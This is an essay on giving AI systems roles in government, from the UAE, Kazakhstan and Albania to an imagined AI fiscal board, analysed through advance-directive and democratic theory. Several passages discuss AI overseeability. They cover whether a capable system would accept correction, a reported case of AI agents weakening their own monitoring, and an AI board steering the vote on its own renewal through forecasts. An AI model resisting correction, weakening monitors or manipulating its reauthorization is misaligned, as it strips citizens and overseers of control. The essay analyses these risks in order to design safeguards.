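The United Arab Emirates planned to make its National Artificial Intelligence System an advisory member of the cabinet and of all federal boards from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*. The system would analyze their decisions and give technical advice. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* reports that the government also aims to use AI agents in half of its sectors and operations within two years.

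Kazakhstan went further by giving an AI system a vote. *First in the Region* (Samruk-Kazyna, 2025) announced that SKAI, a neural network, had joined the board of directors of Samruk-Kazyna, the country's sovereign wealth fund. *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reports that SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance decisions. The fund loaded it with the board's documents going back to 2008. At its first meeting, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year, according to *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025). That account mentions no decision that SKAI's vote decided. SKAI's single vote does not give it a veto over the board, and the citizens of Kazakhstan did not authorize its role in a referendum.

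In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI system called Diella as a minister who would help make public tenders "100 per cent free of corruption" (CP24, 2025). Three days later, the president approved a cabinet of 16 people that did not include Diella. The decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, which has no legal existence, according to the German broadcaster DW. This arrangement is nearly the reverse of self-binding, because a prime minister who wanted to steer a contract would control the system meant to prevent it.

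Lawsuits followed the next year, as did corruption investigations involving Diella's creators, according to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up in the dock*. In September 2026, the economy minister still described AI use in procurement as a goal for autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. When Rama presented a new procurement system that November, he said Diella would assemble each bidder's documents from more than 40 public registers and oversee how officials draft specifications and evaluate bids. The government's summary, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, adds that people will continue to make the decisions.

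## Whether the medical justification carries over to AI-guided institutions

P's clinicians may be justified in holding him to his directive, but that justification depends on facts about him and his illness, most of which have no close counterpart in a country. It therefore may not extend to the imagined fiscal board, which held the country to its referendum by blocking a popular tax cut.

### A majority that can still decide

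The most widely accepted justification for overriding P applies only once he has lost capacity. The American senator John Potter Stockton described constitutions in similar terms in 1871, calling them "the chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments" (quoted in Rothwell's *Ulysses Rebound*, 2025). But the finance minister has not lost capacity. The minister can explain the board's forecast, give reasons to expect faster growth, and say what the government would do if growth disappointed. A voter who just wants lower taxes is making an ordinary political choice.

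The later majority is therefore like P on a day when his assessors find that he has capacity. Overriding its refusal is like enforcing a capacity-insensitive directive, which applies even when the person has capacity. Precedent autonomy can't justify this, because the refusal has the same standing as the earlier decision.

Franklin-Hall's condition, that the earlier decision must better express values the person still holds, is more promising. Suppose the majority still wants to keep the debt below 90% of GDP and passed the tax cut only because it expects 8% growth. The board is then protecting something the majority wants, like a friend who refuses a cigarette to a smoker who still means to quit. But if the majority has decided that lower taxes are worth a debt of 98% of GDP, only the earlier voters wanted what the board is protecting.

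The referendum could have allowed for this difference by letting parliament lift the block with a resolution that accepts the forecast and asks for the tax cut anyway. A government whose priorities had really changed would get its tax cut, though the resolution would embarrass one that hoped nobody would notice the debt. This would make the board much weaker, since it could stop only majorities unwilling to admit what they were doing.

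Kis would say that a more reliable procedure is reason enough for a country to bind itself, even if the majority has not lost its judgment, provided that citizens keep control of whoever they authorize.

The forecasting contests give this reply some support, but the board has power over more than it can reliably judge. The AI system forecasts only the size of the debt, while Kis's legislators and judges can also consider whether the debt matters more than what people would do with the money.

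In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib argue that markets and democracy will remain the best institutions even in a distant future with far more advanced AI. They concede that voting will add less to the accuracy of decisions as technology improves individual predictions, but they expect democracy's ability to correct errors to become more important. Voters can correct errors without knowing the best policy in advance, because they only need to notice that things are going badly and remove the government.

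An override can interfere with this. Voters learn something about the minister's judgment if the tax cut takes effect and the debt soars, but if the board blocks it, the minister can go on promising 8% growth for years. However, voters can dismiss a government more easily than they can get rid of its debts, so the case for an override is stronger where mistakes are hard to undo.

### Who authorized the override

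P is the same man when he signs and when he refuses. In Scholten and colleagues' comparison of German, Dutch and British findings, participants voiced few worries that a directive might be invalid because the past and present selves differ. The problem is much more relevant to an electorate, because its membership changes.

Suppose everyone voted on an override, 60% approved it, and 40% of today's voters have joined the electorate since. If supporters and opponents have died or moved away at the same rate, 60% of the original voters who remain approved the override. Those supporters make up 36% of today's voters (60% of 60%). The other 64% never bound themselves, because 24% voted against the override and 40% had no vote.

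The fiscal board passed with 58%. If new voters replace 2% of the original electorate each year, the share who authorized it falls as follows:

| Years since the referendum | Voters who have joined since | Today's voters who authorized the board |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 56% |
| 4 | 8% | 53% |
| 8 | 16% | 49% |
| 20 | 40% | 35% |

The 19-year limit on a law in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)* comes from counting everyone who was an adult when the law passed, including those who opposed it. Counting only supporters gives a much shorter limit. The society Jefferson imagined has 348,417 adults, and 10,675 people turn 21 each year, so about 3% of the electorate is new each year. Supporters who made up 60% of the electorate when the law passed would fall below half in about five and a half years.

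After two years, 56% of current voters are people who authorized the board, but not all of them are in the position of Ulysses, who wanted the restraint and later wanted to escape it. The other 44% never asked for the board. If most voters now want the tax cut, at least 6 in every 100 must have approved the board and now want what it forbids. There may be many more, but only voters who changed their minds in this way resemble Ulysses. The others who want the tax cut are more like passengers he had tied up along with himself.

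The fairness of the referendum doesn't help the board, because parliament's vote was fair too. A constitution can settle the conflict by ranking referendums above statutes. The override would then have whatever authority the constitution has, and most citizens would be obeying an ordinary constitutional rule rather than keeping a promise they had made.

### No episode and no recovery

P's manias end after a few months, but a preference for lower taxes may last indefinitely, so the board's term has to end on a fixed date. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses the Roman dictatorship, an emergency office limited to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, resolved a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned, which he could do because the crisis had an end. The temptation to borrow returns before every election, so the board is more like someone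 restraining an addict, whose craving may come back for years.

Whoever decides whether the trigger has been met is also less independent in the fiscal case. P's case would go to two psychiatrists and a judge, while the fiscal board can reject a forecast only for an error in the data or the software. A dispute about future growth doesn't count as either, so nobody who could allow the tax cut has to consider the minister's argument. A court hearing would help, provided the court had its own forecasters and could rule that the evidence was too uncertain to justify blocking the tax cut.

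P can also say in September whether his clinicians were right, and his opinion counts for more than it did during the mania because he has regained capacity. Voters who approve of the board in its eighth year have not regained any capacity they had lost. They are a third majority, with no better claim to speak for the country than the second, and they cannot know what the tax cut would have done. Their vote can give the board a fresh mandate without showing that the earlier override was justified.

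### Pressure on the authorizing vote

P's psychiatrist can detain him, so it is hard to be sure he drafts his directive freely. Voters face other pressures. A party that expects to lose the next election may want to limit what the winners can do, and a company that hopes to supply the forecasting system has money to spend on the campaign.

AI can also influence the vote that gives an AI system its power. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes a chapter in which Yardımcı warns that AI can support political manipulation through targeted campaign messages, deepfakes and disinformation. Yardımcı thinks regulation, fact checking, human oversight and better public understanding of AI can reduce the danger. These warnings don't measure how many votes such methods change. But with 58% in favor, messages that moved 8 of every 100 voters from no to yes would account for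 the board's entire majority.

In an ordinary election, people who feel misled can vote differently next time. The referendum restricts what they can do next time, so it needs more protection. As with P's directive, a cooling-off period would help, perhaps with a second vote six months later. The country could also choose the supplier only after the vote, so that no company would know beforehand that it stood to profit. Voters would then be authorizing a system whose record they hadn't seen, though the terms could require that record to meet a published standard.

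### Rost's conditions and tests

The fiscal board's AI system makes one kind of forecast, and people can eventually check many of them. Rost considers a much more powerful institution, run by a system whose reasoning people may be unable to follow. Rost calls it "bounded superintelligent authority" and gives five conditions that it must satisfy:

1. An AI system with abilities far beyond those of any person or human institution, across many matters of government, has a defined role in a structure with several levels of government.
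2. A constitution limits its authority to a named domain, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty.
3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything else.
4. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve it.
5. It needs periodic reauthorization.

Rost also assumes that the system is trying to do its job. The fiscal board roughly satisfies the last four conditions but not the first, since AI forecasters are only about as good as the best human ones. Rost's results therefore do not apply directly to the board as described, but they are a warning about what could happen as the gap between AI and human forecasters widens.

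Rost then applies six tests, trying each one first on an institution that already exists. A system has to pass all of them.

| Test | What it requires | Existing example | Result for the superintelligent institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions that bind them | Sentencing software in Wisconsin | Structural failure that calls for new theory |
| Accountability | The institution discloses what it does, answers for it and can face sanctions | Central banks | Failure that technical progress might remove |
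| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | The Roman dictatorship | Failure that technical progress might remove, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | Citizens can effectively contest its power | The European Commission | Structural failure that calls for new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Authority stays at the lowest level that can use it effectively | National parliaments' objections to EU bills | Structural failure that better design might repair |
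| Institutional resilience | One failure does not bring down the rest of the system | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better design might repair |

A structural failure, in Rost's sense, comes from the gap in ability and persists however people build the institution. The legitimacy failure depends on the distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court ruled that judges could consult a program that predicts reoffending but could not base a sentence on it alone. The program was opaque because its maker kept the method secret, and publishing the method would have fixed that. But if a system is incomprehensible, meaning that no human can follow its reasoning, publishing everything about it would not let citizens judge its reasons.

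The non-domination objection draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. Governments usually respond by giving overseers more power or replacing officials. Rost argues that these remedies no longer work when the domination comes from the gap in ability itself.

Institutional design might fix the other two structural failures, which concern subsidiarity and resilience. Subsidiarity fails because the system's authority tends to spread. Legislatures may give it more to do if it performs well, and in a crisis it may exceed its mandate and win approval afterward. Domains also overlap, so a board that controls borrowing could soon have a plausible reason to supervise pensions. Rost suggests firm constitutional limits, crisis rules written in advance, and an independent body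 to decide where the mandate ends. The system also lacks resilience because everything depends on it. Using several systems that check one another could reduce that risk.

One could object that Rost has fixed the result in advance. The tests come from democratic theory, which requires reasons that citizens can understand, and the institution is defined as one that people may not understand. Rost answers that existing institutions get varied results on the tests, so the tests aren't designed to fail everything. That is true, but the failure on legitimacy still follows almost directly from the definition. The classification is more useful than the overall verdict because it separates problems that better rules could fix from problems they couldn't.

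Rost also considers a more permissive standard from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Citizens then need to assess its record but not its reasoning. The standard suits a forecaster fairly well, but it fails if the system can influence the figures people use to judge it. Rost therefore suggests limiting such a system to domains where people can assess outcomes.

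### Whether the checks fail together

A central bank may explain itself badly and still have to answer a legislature's questions, and politicians can still replace its governors, so weakness in one check need not weaken the others. Rost argues that the checks stop being independent of each other when overseers can no longer evaluate the institution for themselves. Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination then decline together, because citizens can't judge the institution's reasons, a committee can't tell whether its answers are any good, and people who want to contest a decision don't know what to contest.

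Multiple reviews could offer much less protection if the reviewers all rely on the same AI system. Suppose a country has three bodies review each override, and each misses 20% of the wrongful ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of wrongful overrides, or 8 in every 1,000. If they all rely on the same explanation from the same AI system, and it misleads all three whenever it misleads one, they all miss 200 in every 1,000.

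The evidence from existing institutions is mixed. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, also from 2026, Rost applied six tests to five arrangements for governing AI and, as an analogy, to nuclear inspection. American regulation of AI medical devices was strained on one test, and sentencing software and the EU's AI Act were each strained on three. The UK's AI Security Institute was strained or failing on four, and AI companies' voluntary commitments were strained or failing on all six.

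Governance looks weaker where the systems are more capable, but the pattern is uneven. Sentencing software is the simplest technology in the group, yet its governance is rated lower than that of medical devices, whose regulator can order recalls. The companies' commitments cover the most capable systems but are also voluntary, and Rost acknowledges that the comparison can't separate the effects of capability from those of poor design. One person made all the ratings.

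Legitimacy, non-domination and accountability were expected to decline together, but they did not always do so. Rost judged the British institute strained on the first two but adequate on accountability, even though it evaluates some of the most capable models. The claim that the three decline together concerns systems far beyond human ability, so this case doesn't refute it. The proposed mechanism is plausible but has little direct evidence.

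Rost also observes that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how the system works. That makes shutdown a valuable check, but someone still has to decide when to use it, and overseers who can't tell good decisions from bad ones may never see a reason to act on any particular day. If the mandate has an expiry date, they don't have to choose when to end it.

### Who can end the arrangement

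With an early vote after four years and expiry after eight, the fiscal board avoids Mill's objection to the slavery contract. Both safeguards work only if the institution complies and voters can decide freely.

Rost sees three ways in which a very capable system might accept correction. Its values could favor doing so, but this restates the problem of aligning AI with human wishes. Its construction could make resistance impossible, but nobody has demonstrated this in a system that capable. Or it could lack the ability to resist, which contradicts the assumption that it is so capable. Rost leaves open a fourth possibility, that the system might conclude through its own reasoning that it should accept correction. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its AI agents had weakened their own monitoring, so resistance is not purely hypothetical.

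The fiscal board is safer in this respect because its system only produces a number. Officials enforce the block, and they can stop when the law ends the board's power. If the system controlled the treasury's payments directly, ending its mandate would also require taking back control of the software. A country that wants to be able to revoke an override should therefore leave enforcement to people.

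The board could more easily influence the decision to renew it. Suppose the AI system forecasts that lenders will charge more if the board lapses. Lenders may believe the forecast and raise their rates before the vote, making the forecast come true. An extra percentage point of interest on a debt of 80% of GDP would eventually cost 0.8% of GDP a year. It would be safer to forbid the board to forecast the effects of renewing it or letting it lapse, and to give that task to others.

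Dependence can have the same effect. If the finance ministry dismisses its own forecasters because the board's system is better, it may be unable to manage without the board eight years later. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends public AI infrastructure so that governments and citizens do not depend entirely on systems that companies control. It also proposes requiring that humans be able to override AI in high-stakes domains, and adding sunset clauses that end AI decision-making authority on a set date.

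### Locking in and letting lapse

Human institutions have always depended on the cooperation of people who could change their minds. Ulysses's crew might have untied him, and a constitution loses its force if officials stop following it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove much of this dependence. AI could let people make binding commitments that last indefinitely, and a regime could secure permanent loyalty far more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. An earlier generation's decision could then remain in force after everyone who had been willing to enforce it was gone.

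Goldstein and Salib think people who fear lock-in give too little attention to institutions. The best-known argument that lock-in could happen assumes a dominant institution with uncontested economic and military power, and they point out that no such institution has ever existed. Elections, individual rights and the separation of powers help prevent one. They also doubt that groups with different values would want AI to enforce a bargain forever when contracts and legislation offer shorter commitments.

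This is a good reply to predictions that one set of values will permanently control the world, but it is less reassuring about a single domain in one country. A clause requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal might be enough to make the fiscal board very hard to remove, even without an army.

Goldstein and Salib also distinguish two roles for a superintelligent system that reflects on how society should live. They consider it liberal for the system to propose policies and defend them in public, and illiberal for society to be forced to obey it. The fiscal board's system falls between the two, because people must accept its forecasts but voters chose the limit it enforces. Whether a role is liberal also can't depend only on whether the system's power is binding, because Goldstein and Salib cite the American Bill of Rights as a way to put some decisions beyond ordinary lawmaking.

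Another problem with long mandates is that the AI system will change too. After eight years, the version voters approved would probably be obsolete, but its replacement would not have earned the same record. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses one way to preserve a guarantee across versions, in a different setting: each system would help build a successor only if the successor kept the guarantee. It warns that this would be hard to achieve and would deliberately suppress people's ability to modify the system's goals, an ability they may need to prevent accidents. The method could also preserve badly chosen or malicious principles.

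American medical regulation offers a more flexible model. The maker of an AI device can agree in advance with the regulator on which later changes are acceptable, and any other change requires a new review. A fiscal board could accept a new version of its system that forecast past debts at least as well as the old one, and send any more extensive change back to parliament. As Rost notes, such a rule would fail if a system learned to game the agreed limits.

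Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people reauthorize them, perhaps after 20 years. The deadline could also depend on how much computation has taken place, so that it would arrive sooner if AI greatly sped up change. Its historical example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Countries joined under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. According to Forethought, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Intelsat shows that temporary terms can make an agreement easier to reach, but it involved no AI system with an interest in the outcome or the ability to influence it.

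Expiry means that the board's supporters have to win a vote to keep it, which also answers Jefferson's complaint that a power of repeal is not enough. Madison's most serious objection, that a country could be left without a government, does not apply to the fiscal board, because if its mandate lapses, parliament decides how much to borrow, as it did before.

His worry about uncertainty does apply. Someone who buys a 20-year government bond would like the debt limit to last as long as the bond, but an eight-year mandate protects the lender for less than half that time. A 20-year mandate would reassure the lender more, but by its end only 35% of voters would have authorized it. Under the eight-year term, the board has to ask for a new mandate at about the time the people who gave it the first one become a minority.
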